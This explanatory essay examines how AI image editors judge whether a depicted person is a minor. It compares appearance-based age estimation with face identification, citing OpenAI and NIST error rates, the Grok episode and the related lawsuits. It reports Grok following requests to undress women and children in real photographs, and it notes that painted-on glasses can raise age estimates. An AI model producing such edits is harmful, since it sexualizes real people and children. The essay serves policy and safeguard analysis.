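# Recognizing a person's identity to learn their actual age in image-edit safeguards

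## Apparent age, actual age and the photograph's date

An AI image editor takes a photograph and a written instruction, such as "put me on a beach", and returns an altered picture. Companies that offer these tools often apply stricter rules to pictures of minors (people under 18) than to pictures of adults. To do this, the tool has to classify the person in the photograph as a minor or an adult. A photograph gives a fair idea of how old someone looks, but it does not contain a date of birth. To get one, a company has to work out who the person is, for instance by face recognition, or rely on what someone says.

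The uploader, the user who gives the photograph to the tool, is often not the person depicted, even though the uploader is the obvious person to ask. The depicted person may not know about the upload.

### How an editor handles an upload

Products differ in the details, but the usual sequence is short:

1. The uploader supplies a photograph and an instruction.
2. Automatic checks run on both. A text filter screens the instruction for forbidden requests, and a classifier (a program that sorts pictures into categories) screens the photograph. Some products give both to a single model, since an instruction that is harmless for one picture can be harmful for another.
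3. If the request passes, the image model produces the edited picture.
4. A further check runs on the result before the uploader receives it.

A rule about minors can apply at step 2, at step 4, or in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company writes for its model. At step 2 the face is still the original one, but by step 4 the edit may have changed it. Adding a beard or wrinkles raises the age that a program would estimate from the face, so a check on the result alone could pass a picture that a check on the upload would have stopped. A vague instruction can also produce a result that nobody could have foreseen from the upload, so companies have reason to check both.

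The company also decides which edits to refuse once the tool classifies someone as a minor. It might refuse every edit, or allow a new background but refuse swimwear. A wrong classification matters little under a mild rule but a good deal more under a strict one.

### Four operations on a face

People use "face recognition" loosely for four operations, which need different things and give different things back.

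Face detection determines whether a picture contains a face and where it is. It outputs a box around the face, with no name or age.

Age estimation uses a model trained on many faces labelled with ages to predict an age or age band from the face inside the box. It needs no database of known people and works as well on an unknown person as on a known one. OpenAI runs a classifier of this general kind on uploaded photographs.

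Verification checks whether two faces belong to the same person. The program turns each face into a face template, a list of numbers computed so that two pictures of one person give similar lists, and then measures how similar the two lists are. If the similarity passes a threshold set by the developer, the program reports a match. Phones use verification to unlock, and identity checks use it to compare a selfie with a passport photograph. Verification needs a second picture of someone whose identity is already known.

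Identification compares one face with many. The program computes a template for the new face and searches a gallery, a database of named templates, for the closest one. It may return a name, or report that no template is close enough. Each face added to the gallery increases the chance of a wrong match, and the program cannot identify a person who is not in it.

Verification and identification both link a face to a record. Any age comes from that record, which may lack an age or have the wrong one. Checking someone's age with face recognition therefore always takes two steps, a match and a look-up, and either can fail.

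A program can easily estimate how old someone looks without identifying them. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, used a Google vision model to analyze 20,000 images generated by the chatbot Grok. The model assessed separately whether each image contained a human, how old the person appeared, whether they were in minimal clothing, and whether they were a recognizable public figure. It gave an apparent age even for people it could not name. It found public figures in only 6% of the images. Naming them is a form of identification, although the model relied on what it had learned in training rather than searching a separate gallery.

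### Three ages

A tool might be meant to determine any of three ages. Apparent age is how old the person looks in the image. Actual age now is the person's age today, counted from their date of birth. Age at capture is how old the person was when the photograph was taken. The two actual ages are nearly the same for a picture taken last week, so the distinction between them is easy to overlook.

In three recurring cases, a person's apparent age, age when photographed and current age do not all match. The young-looking adult is a woman of 24 who looks 16. The older-looking minor is a boy of 16 who looks 22. The childhood photograph shows someone who was a minor when it was taken and is now an adult.

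Childhood photographs, a hard case for face matching, are the subject of several lawsuits. Ashley St. Clair, a 27-year-old writer and political strategist who is the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, sued Musk's AI company xAI in New York on January 15, 2026. The suit claims that xAI's chatbot, Grok, altered real photographs of St. Clair, including childhood ones, into sexual images, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). Newsday reported that the suit alleges one of the pictures showed her at 14, fully dressed, and that Grok altered it to show her in a bikini.

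| Case | Apparent age | Actual age now | Age at capture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Young-looking adult (recent photograph) | 16, minor | 24, adult | 24, adult |
| Older-looking minor (recent photograph) | 22, adult | 16, minor | 16, minor |
| Childhood photograph (as St. Clair alleges) | probably near 14, minor | 27, adult | 14, minor |

The appeal of finding out the actual age is that a date of birth would correct the errors caused by judging the young-looking adult and the older-looking minor by appearance. The tool would stop refusing the woman and start protecting the boy.

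With the childhood photograph, by contrast, identifying St. Clair would have led to the wrong age. Suppose Grok had run a face-matching step. St. Clair had about a million followers on X, so her face would have been easy to add to a gallery. The match would have succeeded, the look-up would have returned 27, and the tool would have applied its rule for adults to a picture of a 14-year-old, even though every component worked correctly. An age estimator that didn't identify her would probably have done better, though that depends on how old she looked in the picture.

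The natural fix is to look up the person's date of birth and calculate their age on the day the photograph was taken, not their age today. This requires the photograph's date, which is hard to get. Cameras usually record the time of capture in the image file, but a screenshot has the date of the screenshot, a scan of a printed picture has the date of the scan, and websites often strip this information from the pictures they display. An uploader can also change the date to deceive the tool.

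If the record gives an age of 27 and the face looks 14, the picture is presumably old. But if the record gives 24 and the face looks 16, the picture could be a week old and show a young-looking adult, or it could be eight years old and show someone who looked her age at 16. The right answer is different in each case, even though the two ages are the same. Without the photograph's date, a company has to decide which age to rely on. If it relies on the apparent age, the match has added nothing, and if it relies on the recorded age, it fails people in St. Clair's position.

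### The Grok episode

Most of the public argument about these tools in 2026 stems from events in the few weeks around New Year. In December 2025 X, Musk's social network, opened Grok's image generation and editing to all its users. They could tag Grok's account under another person's post to request an edited version of the photograph, and Grok posted the result publicly. Interest rose sharply on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Many of the requests asked Grok to undress women and children in real photographs. X limited the feature to paying users on January 8 and added further restrictions the following week.

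The uploader and the depicted person seem to have been mostly strangers here. Bouchaud found that in 97.5% of replies that mentioned Grok, the person tagging the chatbot was not the author of the original post, but this figure is only a rough guide to the edits because it covers every use of Grok, including ordinary questions. The same report describes teenagers who posted pictures of themselves with an innocent request, such as to appear as a ballerina. Other users then replied with sexual or degrading instructions, which Grok also followed.

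The most quoted figure from this period is 23,000 sexualized images of children. It comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, which drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok produced between December 29 and January 8. In the Center's table, reprinted in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of the sampled images count as sexualized, and 101 of those are labeled "Likely Children". Scaling 101 up to the full total gives 23,338. A count that small has a sampling error of about a fifth in either direction, so a range of about 19,000 to 28,000 would be fairer.

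The Center had little choice but to count people by apparent age. Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini assessed each image for realism, sexual content and the age of the people in it. Researchers then checked by hand every image the model had marked as showing a child. This check could remove adults wrongly marked as children, but it could not recover children the model had taken for adults. The Center also kept only people "clearly under the age of 18", according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. The count would therefore miss an older-looking minor but probably include an edited picture of St. Clair at 14.

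The Center did not examine the original photographs or the prompts, so it is unknown how many of the 23,338 images were edits of real photographs and how many showed people Grok had invented. An invented person has no actual age, so face matching cannot help and only apparent age can be judged. Some retellings also overstate the finding. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. The figure is an estimate, not a minimum, and the Center's category of "sexualized" images includes people in swimwear, which makes it broader than most legal definitions of abuse material.

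Bouchaud found consistent results in 20,000 images from a slightly earlier date. About 2% showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, and a manual search of that group found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal clothing. More important for the question of age, the women in Grok's pictures had a median apparent age of 22.5, and 92% of them appeared to be under 30. An age estimator that is off by four or five years would put many people in this population on the wrong side of 18, classing some adults as minors and some minors as adults, though it would be accurate enough for a group of fifty-year-olds.

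### The lawsuits

St. Clair's case soon became a dispute over where it should be heard. xAI moved the suit to federal court and countersued in Texas on the same day, alleging that St. Clair had broken the terms of service that every X user accepts. St. Clair replied that those terms do not apply because her suit concerns images that others made of her, not her own use of the platform (Nolan, 2026, *Why Ashley St. Clair, MAGA influencer and Elon Musk’s ex*). xAI has since asked the Texas court to let its own suit proceed, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*.

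Other people have made similar allegations. In August 2026 a Wyoming woman joined a lawsuit over thousands of abusive images that Grok allegedly generated from a childhood photograph, as Mullick (2026) reported in *Woman sues xAI over Grok-generated abuse images*. In November Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*, reported further cases that Bloomberg had investigated. A Wisconsin woman alleges that someone used Grok to make explicit images of her from a middle school graduation picture, taken when she was 14. A group in Tennessee is suing over naked images made from school photographs. Barmann (2026), in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*, dates the Tennessee suit, a class action by three teenagers, to March. xAI denies responsibility in these cases and says that users generated the images.

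These cases differ in the plaintiffs' ages. If the Wisconsin plaintiff is now an adult, the allegation has the same structure as St. Clair's, except that an ordinary person from Wisconsin is unlikely to be in a gallery of public figures. A teenager suing over a recent school photograph may still be a minor, in which case a date of birth would have confirmed the age apparent from their face.

On November 23, 2026, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon also sued X, SpaceX and xAI, which by then was owned by SpaceX and had been renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence. According to Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*, Virginia alleges that the companies left out industry-standard safeguards and that Grok's published system prompt said words like "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily imply that someone is underage. If that is accurate, the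 company instructed the model to give less weight to one of the few hints about age that an instruction can contain.

Both states rely on consumer protection law and mainly complain that the companies misled the public about the product's safety. A court could decide that complaint without saying which of the three ages counts. The company answers that people who made such images deliberately got around its safeguards. It also says that it built its protections to refuse every request for "explicit images of minors or real people", in a statement quoted by Silverman (2026) in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*. A tool that refuses all explicit images of real people does not need to determine whether the person in such a request is 14 or 27.

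### Five positions

A company that runs an image editor can take one of five positions on age, and the picture of St. Clair at 14 shows fairly clearly how they differ.

The tool can judge age by appearance without identifying anyone. It would then probably have treated the picture as one of a minor, and it would also keep refusing edits for the 24-year-old woman who looks 16.

A company can match the face against a database and look up the person's date of birth. This correctly identifies a young-looking adult as an adult, but it also classifies St. Clair as an adult in a photograph taken when she was a minor, unless the company knows the photograph's date.

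A narrower version would recognize only public figures and judge everyone else's age by appearance. St. Clair might well count as a public figure, in which case it would make the same mistake with her. It would probably avoid the mistake with the woman in Wisconsin, because she is not famous.

The company can ask someone to vouch for the depicted person's age or consent. If it asks the uploader, it is relying on the person who wants the edit. To ask the depicted person, it first has to reach someone who may not have an account with the company or know about the request.

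Alternatively, a company can refuse to undress any real person who has not agreed to it, whatever their age. That rule settles the St. Clair picture without an age estimate, an identity match or a form to fill in. The tool would then need the person's age only for edits that the company allows for a consenting adult but refuses for a minor.

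## Judging by appearance and identifying no one

Judging by appearance needs the least information of the five positions. The company holds no gallery, names or dates of birth, so it can't lose them in a breach or be forced to hand them to a court.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory that tests face software, treats age estimation and face recognition as different technologies. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* that the operator of an age estimator can delete the photograph as soon as it has the estimate. Biometric privacy law may not make the same distinction between the two technologies.

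The method also applies the same check to everyone, whether a middle school student in Wisconsin or a film star. It can also handle the invented people and most of the childhood photographs on which face matching fails.

Perhaps most important, the company can choose which kind of mistake its tool makes more often. No age estimator is reliable for people close to 18, but a company can set one to count doubtful faces as minors. The tool will then refuse edits for some adults and miss fewer children. Supporters can argue that this is a good trade because a wrongly refused edit does little harm compared with a sexual image of a child.

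### OpenAI's classifier of March 2025

The clearest public example of such a design is in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers the safeguards around 4o image generation, the image tool OpenAI added to ChatGPT that March. The design is no longer current, because OpenAI has since released several newer image models, but it is still worth studying because OpenAI published error rates for it.

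OpenAI started from a classifier for under-18s that it had built for Sora, its video generator. The new version ran on every uploaded image and returned one of three labels:

- no photorealistic person
- photorealistic adult
- photorealistic child

"Photorealistic" means that the person looks like someone in a photograph, so a cartoon of a child should get the first label. The classifier was meant to return "child" for any picture containing both an adult and a child, which would include most family snapshots. OpenAI also tuned it to label borderline cases "child".

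At launch, ChatGPT refused to edit any uploaded picture labelled as showing a photorealistic child, whatever the instruction. It therefore refused even harmless edits, such as replacing the sky in a photograph of a girl on a football pitch. It would still generate a photorealistic child from a text description, within OpenAI's other policies.

OpenAI had other safeguards besides the age classifier, and some of them could still protect a child whom the classifier missed. OpenAI used software from Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, to compare uploads with known child abuse images, and a second Thorn program to find new abuse images. OpenAI also used a classifier to detect sexual content involving minors and had stricter safeguards against sexual deepfakes of anyone.

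OpenAI tested the classifier on close to 4,000 images, about half of them with a photorealistic person.

| Category | Images | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photorealistic child | 1,113 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Photorealistic adult | 919 | 0.80 | 0.776 |
| Any photorealistic person | 2,033 | 0.905 | 0.99 |

Recall is the share of pictures in a category that got the right label. Precision is the share of pictures with a given label that belonged in that category.

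A recall of 0.97 for children means that the classifier missed about 33 of the 1,113. For adults, a recall of 0.776 means that it failed to label about 206 of the 919 as adults. OpenAI didn't publish which labels they got instead, but according to the last row of the table, the classifier failed to notice a person in only about 1% of the pictures that had one, or roughly 20 pictures. Even if all 20 showed adults, it must have labelled about 186 adults as children, so roughly one adult in five would have had an edit refused.

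The precision figure means that four out of five "child" labels were right in a test where children outnumbered adults. An editor presumably receives far more pictures of adults, so a smaller share of its "child" labels would probably be right.

Suppose that 1,000 uploads each show one person and that 5% of them show children. The classifier would flag about 48 of the 50 children and, at the test's error rate, up to 213 of the 950 adults. That makes about 261 flags, of which fewer than one in five would be correct. With the lower estimate of 186 misjudged adults in the test, the share would be almost exactly one in five. If only 1% of uploads showed children, about one flag in 24 would be correct, and if 20% did, about half would be.

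The 5% is invented, since OpenAI gave no figure for the share of uploads that show children. The company may also have filled its test with difficult cases. If so, the classifier would wrongly flag ordinary adults less often than the test suggests. OpenAI acknowledged that the classifier might flag younger-looking adults as children.

Whether these numbers are good depends on the company's goal. In the illustration, the cautious tuning serves its purpose by letting through only one or two children out of 50, but it also means that most of the people refused are adults.

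### The 2026 safeguards

OpenAI now relies on a more general check. Its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April, describes the main safeguard as a "safety reasoning model", trained by OpenAI to reason about what a user wants and whether the company's policies allow it. This model checks the text and images that go into the generator and then the finished picture. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes an additional check that analyzes the uploaded image and the instruction together to catch malicious edits. For both image generators, OpenAI reports running several sets of evaluations for high-risk categories involving minors.

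Unlike the three labels, a check of this kind could in principle allow the new sky and refuse the swimsuit for the same girl. It could also use clues outside the face, such as a school uniform. OpenAI doesn't describe how the model judges age, so it is hard to know how much of this happens in practice.

Judging age by appearance is also harder to evaluate, because neither card has separate accuracy figures for age. The nearest figures cover all forbidden images together. In its test of Images 2.0 in the standard mode, OpenAI used prompts designed to produce violations, and its checks caught 658 of the 685 images that broke its rules, or 96%. In the slower "thinking" mode, the checks caught 406 of 464, or 87.5%, though that mode produced far fewer such images to begin with.

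OpenAI broke down the Images 2.5 results by subject but included no row for minors. Of the prompts meant to produce sexual images, 0.52% led to a forbidden image that the user would have seen, compared with 2.07% for Images 2.0. Those percentages fit one and four images out of about 193, and OpenAI found no statistically significant difference. A tool that refused to make sexual images of anyone could score well on this measure even if it were poor at telling a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old.

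In its 2026 cards, OpenAI neither repeats nor lifts its 2025 ban on edits of children, so it is unclear whether such edits are allowed now. When OpenAI announced the ban, it promised only to evaluate whether it could safely allow them later. The combined check of image and instruction would be useful if OpenAI had relaxed the rule, but it is just as useful for edits of adults, so it is weak evidence either way.

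### What NIST measures

NIST's tests are more informative about the accuracy of age estimates than any of these cards. Developers submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on about eleven million government photographs for which it knows the person's age. The photographs are visa pictures from Mexico, American police mugshots, portraits from immigration offices and webcam pictures from US border crossings. The August 2025 edition has results for 33 algorithms.

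For people aged 18 to 24 in the immigration office portraits, the mean absolute error (the average gap between estimated age and actual age at capture) ranged from 2.2 years for the best algorithm to 5.9 for the worst. Most algorithms did worse on the border pictures, where the lighting is poorer and people often don't face the camera. The error for one of Yoti's algorithms rose from 3.3 years to 4.3. Ages are probably even harder to estimate from many of the pictures uploaded to an image editor. NIST also left out cosmetics and disguises, which an uploader could use to fool the check. In a short video that Hanaoka and colleagues analyzed, thick-rimmed glasses alone tended to raise the estimates, and an uploader could paint glasses onto a photo in seconds.

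Age is easy to estimate from appearance in young children, but difficult in the late teens. On the Mexican visa pictures, the most accurate algorithm was off by about four months for babies under one, compared with 3.5 years for thirty-year-olds.

Mean error doesn't show how often a 17-year-old passes as an adult, so NIST also measures Challenge-25. This copies a practice from alcohol sales, where sellers accept anyone who appears to be 25 or older and ask everyone else for proof. With one algorithm from the French company Idemia, 0.1% of 14-year-olds, 1.9% of 17-year-olds and 10.2% of 20-year-olds passed. When a minor passes, NIST calls it a "false positive", which is the reverse of OpenAI's test, where a false alarm is an adult labeled "child".

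Those low rates depend on the seven-year margin. If a tool accepted anyone who appeared to be 18, even a good estimator would pass close to half of all 17-year-olds, assuming it overestimates age as often as it underestimates it.

A higher threshold protects more minors but also stops more adults, as the table shows for four algorithms on the office portraits. The figures for adults give equal weight to every year of age from 18 to 71. The last row is calculated for an imaginary estimator that is never wrong.

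| Algorithm | 17-year-olds passed at 25 | Adults stopped at 25 | 17-year-olds passed at 28 | Adults stopped at 28 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regula | 2.4% | 12.6% | 0.5% | 19.0% |
| Idemia (second version) | 1.9% | 14.0% | 0.7% | 19.4% |
| Yoti (third version) | 6.7% | 9.2% | 1.9% | 15.2% |
| Viante | 37.3% | 3.6% | 9.5% | 10.5% |
| Perfect estimator | 0% | 13.0% | 0% | 18.5% |

The perfect estimator stops 13% of adults at a threshold of 25, because seven of the 54 ages from 18 to 71 are below 25. Regula's algorithm stops almost the same share. So with a good algorithm, most of the adults who are stopped are stopped because of the safety margin, and a better algorithm would reduce their number only by letting the company choose a smaller margin. Viante's algorithm stops few adults, seemingly because it overestimates ages, and it lets more than a third of the 17-year-olds through.

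### Differences by sex and region

NIST reports results by region of birth, as a rough proxy for ethnicity, rather than by skin tone. It considers skin tone hard to recover reliably from photographs, and expects algorithms to also respond to many other features, such as the jaw and eyebrows.

At a threshold of 25, Regula's algorithm passed about 7% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa, about 2% of those born in Eastern Europe and 1.3% of those born in East Asia. It passed 0.3% or fewer of the 17-year-old boys from each region. Innovatrics' algorithm passed 17% of the East African girls and 2% of the East African boys. The samples are fairly small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but most algorithms pass girls more often than boys. A single threshold would therefore protect girls less well than boys, which matters for an image editor because many of the Grok requests were to undress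 women and children.

Later results are somewhat better. *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, a trade press report by Biometric Update on the May 15, 2026 edition, gives the lowest false positive rate for Challenge-25 as 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point, from a new Dermalog algorithm. Average errors and the gaps between groups were falling among the newest entries. In September, *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) put the mean error that NIST recorded at 3.08 years.

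No age estimation algorithm is best for every use. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* that the rankings change with the ages that matter most, the demographic group, the image resolution and the threshold. A company that runs an image editor should therefore test candidates on pictures like those its users upload, including many of teenage girls.

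### Meta's visual age analysis

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses visual age analysis for a different purpose, to find account holders under 13. It announced the feature in May 2026 in *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences*. Its AI scans photos and videos for visual clues about age, and Meta combines the results with clues in text, such as a mention of a school grade or a birthday party.

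The company wrote, "We want to be clear: this is not facial recognition," and added that the AI does not identify the specific person in the image. On July 31 it corrected the post to explain that the AI has learned general visual patterns that suggest a minor is in the picture, and that it doesn't create "facial fingerprints" or use biometric data to identify whether someone is underage.

Meta's description matches NIST's distinction on the first point. The claim about biometric data goes further and is partly legal. Meta's post includes no error rates for the visual analysis.

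A federal judge entered a consent judgment against Meta on August 26, 2026. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release* says the terms include numerical limits on error, an independent auditor and obligations that last ten years. According to Fortune (2026), the agreement sets specific goals for false positives, meaning minors whom the system identifies as over 18, and requires regular outside audits. OpenAI's cards for its image tools describe no comparable outside check. An image company could adopt one without identifying anybody, since an auditor only needs test photographs of people whose ages are known.

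Meta also has a remedy that an image editor lacks. If its system wrongly classifies an account as a child's, Meta deactivates the account, but the holder can get it back by proving their age. The person in an uploaded photograph may not know about it, and so may have no chance to object.

### Two people who look the same

The main objection to this position is that better technology can't eliminate all its errors. If nothing in a photograph of the woman of 24 who looks 16 distinguishes her from a girl of 16, no classifier can tell them apart, however much data its developer collects.

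Suppose that 100 uploads look alike in every respect that bears on age, and that 70 show minors and 30 show adults. Labeling them all "child" produces 30 mistakes, and labeling them all "adult" produces 70. Nothing in the pictures would let a classifier make fewer than 30. Any further evidence of age has to come from outside the picture, either from a record or from what someone says.

It is less clear how many adults are in this position. A model might be able to distinguish two faces that look the same to a person, and Hanaoka and colleagues leave open whether neural networks can find information about age that people cannot. On a set of visa photographs that NIST used in both 2014 and 2024, the best mean error in estimating age fell from 4.3 years to 3.1. A better model would probably give the right label to some of the adults whom OpenAI's classifier flagged in 2025.

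But some errors come from the person's appearance rather than the particular picture. The artist Noah Kalina has photographed himself daily since 2000, and NIST ran its algorithms on 1,991 of the pictures. The estimates varied from day to day for no obvious reason, and averaging over many pictures would smooth out that variation. The algorithms that NIST tested first also generally overestimated Kalina's age by about five years, often for the entire period, and underestimated it in very few pictures. Adding more photographs would not correct this error, which is like the one people make with the 16-year-old boy who looks 22.

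NIST's test also lets the algorithm receive an earlier photograph of the same person, taken at a known age. The algorithm could then correct its estimate for someone who looks, for example, five years older than they are. But an image-editing system would have to identify the person to find that earlier photograph.

### The price of caution

The usual reply is that all of this is true, but the threshold can account for it. If the tool can't tell the woman from the girl, it should treat both as minors, and the woman loses only an edit.

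A simple calculation shows when that reply works. Let *p* be the chance that the person is a minor, *H* the harm of making the edit if they are, and *C* the cost of refusing it if they are an adult. Refusing is the better choice when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If making the edit for a minor would be 1,000 times as bad as refusing an adult, the tool should refuse whenever the chance that the person is a minor is above about 0.1%. That would cover most people who look to be in their early twenties, and perhaps some older ones. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it should refuse only when the chance is above 50%. These numbers are made up, but by this reasoning the reply seems strong for edits involving a swimsuit or anything sexual and weak for edits that replace the sky. OpenAI's blanket ban at launch is hard to defend on this basis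 unless the company doubted that it could tell harmless instructions from harmful ones, which may have been a reasonable doubt for a new product.

A threshold of 25 also helps protect minors who look older than they are. The 16-year-old boy who looks 22 passes at a threshold of 18 but not at 25. The tool refuses the 24-year-old woman who looks 16 at either threshold. At 25, it also refuses adults like a 22-year-old woman who looks her age.

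There may be a lot of them. NIST's figure of about 13% of adults applies only if people of every age from 18 to 71 are equally likely to turn up, and image editors seem to attract much younger faces. Half of the women in the Grok pictures that Bouchaud analyzed appeared to be 22.5 or younger, so a threshold of 25 would have stopped more than half of them. The loss may be small if the company applies the threshold only to sexual edits, but if it applies the threshold to every edit, the product stops working for a large part of its likely market.

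The burden is uneven in other ways. The algorithms that let more girls through can also stop more men. Biometric Update reports that an Entrust algorithm wrongly stopped 6.0% of adult women and 12.8% of adult men in NIST's test. OpenAI's rule for mixed pictures disadvantages parents, because a child anywhere in the frame blocks the edit. Because looking young is a lasting trait, the same adults are refused repeatedly, while most people over 30 never are.

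Who uploaded the picture also matters. If a stranger uploads a photograph of the 24-year-old and asks for an edit, the burden of a wrong refusal falls on the stranger, and the woman might well be glad of the refusal. The burden falls on her if she uploads her own photograph or has asked a friend to edit it.

In a shop, Challenge-25 delays her by a minute, because she can show a passport and buy the wine. Rijo likewise describes adults whom Challenge-25 diverts, and NIST's definition of the policy includes a further age check after the estimate. An image editor that judges by appearance alone has no further check, so it will refuse her next photograph as well, and will probably keep doing so for several years.

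## Matching the face against a database to find a date of birth

A date of birth could provide the further check that an image editor lacks. If the tool could identify the 24-year-old woman and look up her date of birth, it could confirm her age even though she looks 16, as a shop can by checking her passport.

Accuracy is the strongest argument for identifying people. A company with an accurate record for each person could in principle get all 100 look-alike uploads right, while a classifier would get at least 30 wrong. The company would also protect the 16-year-old boy who looks 22, and it could drop the safety margin that blocks so many young adults.

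Identity is also harder to disguise than age. Glasses can raise an age estimate, but they don't change the date of birth on record. In *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) describes a NIST demonstration with photographs of himself. He put a portrait from 2004 into a gallery with 12 million other people. Recent algorithms ranked it first, with a high score, when he searched with a picture of himself in sunglasses, one in full profile and one from 2021.

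### From a face to an age

To get from an upload to an age at capture, the tool has to complete seven steps:

1. Detect the face. In a group photograph, the program also has to work out which person the instruction is about.
2. Compute a template. Blur, shadow or a beauty filter can change the result.
3. Search the gallery. The program ranks the records by similarity, but the depicted person may not have one.
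4. Accept or reject the best match. The program accepts the top record if its score is above a threshold. A low threshold lets strangers through, and a high one rejects some correct matches.
5. Read the date of birth. The record may not have one, or it may have one that the person invented when opening an account.
6. Find the capture date. The file may have no date or the wrong one.
7. Subtract the date of birth from the capture date.

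The score in step 4 is not a probability. Grother, Ngan and Watson note in *NIST Symposium* that developers use different scales and that there is no standard one. For two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, Idemia's algorithm gave a score of about 6,804 and Paravision's gave 0.41, and both count as strong matches. A company that changes its algorithm therefore has to choose a new threshold.

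The success rates of these steps multiply. Suppose that 60% of depicted people are in the gallery, that the program finds 98% of those, that 95% of their records have the right date of birth, and that half of the photographs have a reliable capture date. The tool then gets a trustworthy age for about 28% of people. Perfect matching would raise that by less than one percentage point. A better face algorithm might therefore hardly help, although these figures are made up and can't be used to predict how a real product would perform.

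### The missing capture date

Step 6 is the weakest because ordinary file dates are easy to lose or change. Some newer cameras sign the date cryptographically, which makes later tampering visible. But anyone can use such a camera to photograph an old print of a 14-year-old, and the new image will carry a genuine signature with today's date.

A photograph's missing date matters more for adults than for minors, because nobody was older in a photograph than they are now. If the record shows that the boy is 16 today, he is a minor in every photograph of him. If the record shows that the woman is 24 today, she was an adult only in photographs from the last six years, so the company needs good evidence that her picture is that recent, though it doesn't need the exact date.

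St. Clair was 27 when she sued, so the limit for her would have been nine years. The picture that allegedly showed her at 14 was about 13 years old. If someone had scanned a print of it in January 2026, the file would have that date, and the subtraction in step 7 would give her age as 27 even though the search had found the right person.

A cautious company could apply its rules for minors whenever either the face or the record indicates a minor. That would protect the boy, and probably St. Clair at 14. It would not help the young-looking adult, because her face would still trigger the rules. Without a trustworthy capture date, a company can safely use a match to add protection but not to remove it.

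### Who is in the gallery

The boy benefits only if the gallery has a record of him, and it probably doesn't.

Passport and driving licence agencies have photographs alongside verified dates of birth, but an image company can't ordinarily search those records. Banks and identity-checking firms have verified dates of birth for their customers, most of whom are adults. A social network has many more faces, but its birthdays are mostly whatever users entered, and a child below the minimum age has a reason to enter an earlier year. Search engines that copy faces from the web can have billions of pictures, but these rarely come with a date of birth.

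All of these sources cover children poorly. Many children are too young for a driving licence or an account with an identity check. A child's passport has a reliable date of birth, but the photograph may be several years old, and a child's face changes a lot in that time. Rules on consent and scraping also restrict what a company may collect.

A company could ask parents to register their children. It would then hold the names, faces and birthdays of a great many children, and the gallery would be of little use unless most children took part. If the gallery covered 5% of minors, the match could protect at most five of every 100 older-looking minors. False matches would leave some of the other 95 worse off than before.

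### False matches

Let *f* be the false match rate, the chance that the faces of two different people score above the threshold, and let *N* be the number of people in the gallery. A single comparison avoids a false match with probability 1 − *f*. If the comparisons are independent, all *N* of them avoid one with probability (1 − *f*)^*N*. The chance of at least one false match is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*.

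Grother notes that Apple gives a false match rate of about one in a million for Face ID. That is good enough for a phone, which compares a face only with its owner's. At the same rate, searching a gallery of ten million people would produce ten false matches on average, with a 99.995% chance of at least one.

| People in the gallery | Chance of a false match at one in a million | Chance of a false match at one in a billion |
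| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 63% | 0.1% |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 1% |

The top row is closer to a small gallery of celebrities.

If the person in the image has a record in the database, a false match often does no harm, because the correct record usually scores higher. Most minors would have no record, so the highest score would belong to a stranger, and a database made up almost entirely of adults would almost always return an adult's date of birth. A false match could therefore remove protection from a child whom the tool would have protected based on appearance alone.

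The formula also treats any two people as equally similar, but relatives tend to look more alike than strangers. Grother and colleagues placed a photograph of Mei Ngan, one of the presenters, in a gallery of 12 million mugshots and searched with a picture of Ngan's sister. Ten algorithms ranked Ngan first, though with weak scores. For an image editor, mistaking one identical twin for the other is harmless, since they have the same date of birth, but mistaking a girl of 16 for her 20-year-old sister would mean treating a minor as an adult.

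Some groups also get more false matches than others. Grother highlights results at a threshold meant to allow two false alarms per 1,000 searches. About one in 16 searches for East Asian women returned the wrong person, compared with about one in 1,300 for East European men.

Operators of large galleries limit false matches by setting a much higher threshold. NIST compares algorithms with false positives fixed at three per 1,000 searches, according to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score*. In a gallery of 12 million, that requires a false match rate of roughly one in four billion. A popular image editor would still make many errors at that setting. Grok made nearly half a million images a day in the first days of January 2026. If an editor ran 500,000 searches a day for people outside its gallery, 1,500 of them would return someone else's date of birth.

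A higher threshold also rejects more correct matches. Low-scoring matches are lost first, such as those involving a blurred snapshot or a face that has changed a lot since the gallery photograph.

### Accuracy on adults

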